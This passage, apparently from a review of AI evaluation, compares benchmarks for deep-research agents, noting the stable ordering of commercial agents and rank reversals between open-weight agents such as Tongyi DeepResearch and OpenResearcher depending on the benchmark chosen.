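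*DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026) ranks 40 automatically written surveys of scientific literature by academic value and compares this ranking with those from existing survey benchmarks. Kendall's tau is between 0.36 and 0.45, which means the existing benchmarks order about 70% of survey pairs the same way as the academic-value ranking. Agreement on how agents rank should be higher, because averaging each agent's scores over many reports removes some of the noise.

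The commercial agents rank in a fairly stable order across benchmarks. Google's agent scores higher than OpenAI's, and OpenAI's higher than Perplexity's, on DeepResearch Bench, FINDER and Sharma and colleagues' benchmark. The gap between Google's and OpenAI's agents is often small, and in *DEER* OpenAI's leads by 6.50 to 6.42 out of 10. The studies may also have tested different versions of the agents.

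The larger differences between the open-weight agents appear on both DeepResearch Bench and LiveResearchBench, where QUEST-30B and QUEST-35B score above Tongyi DeepResearch and OpenResearcher. The order within each pair depends on the benchmark. Tongyi DeepResearch leads OpenResearcher by 5.1 points on DeepResearch Bench and trails it by 5.0 on LiveResearchBench. Their averages on open-ended tasks are nearly identical and do not show this reversal. If a developer used only one benchmark, the choice of benchmark would determine which of the two agents appeared to write better reports.
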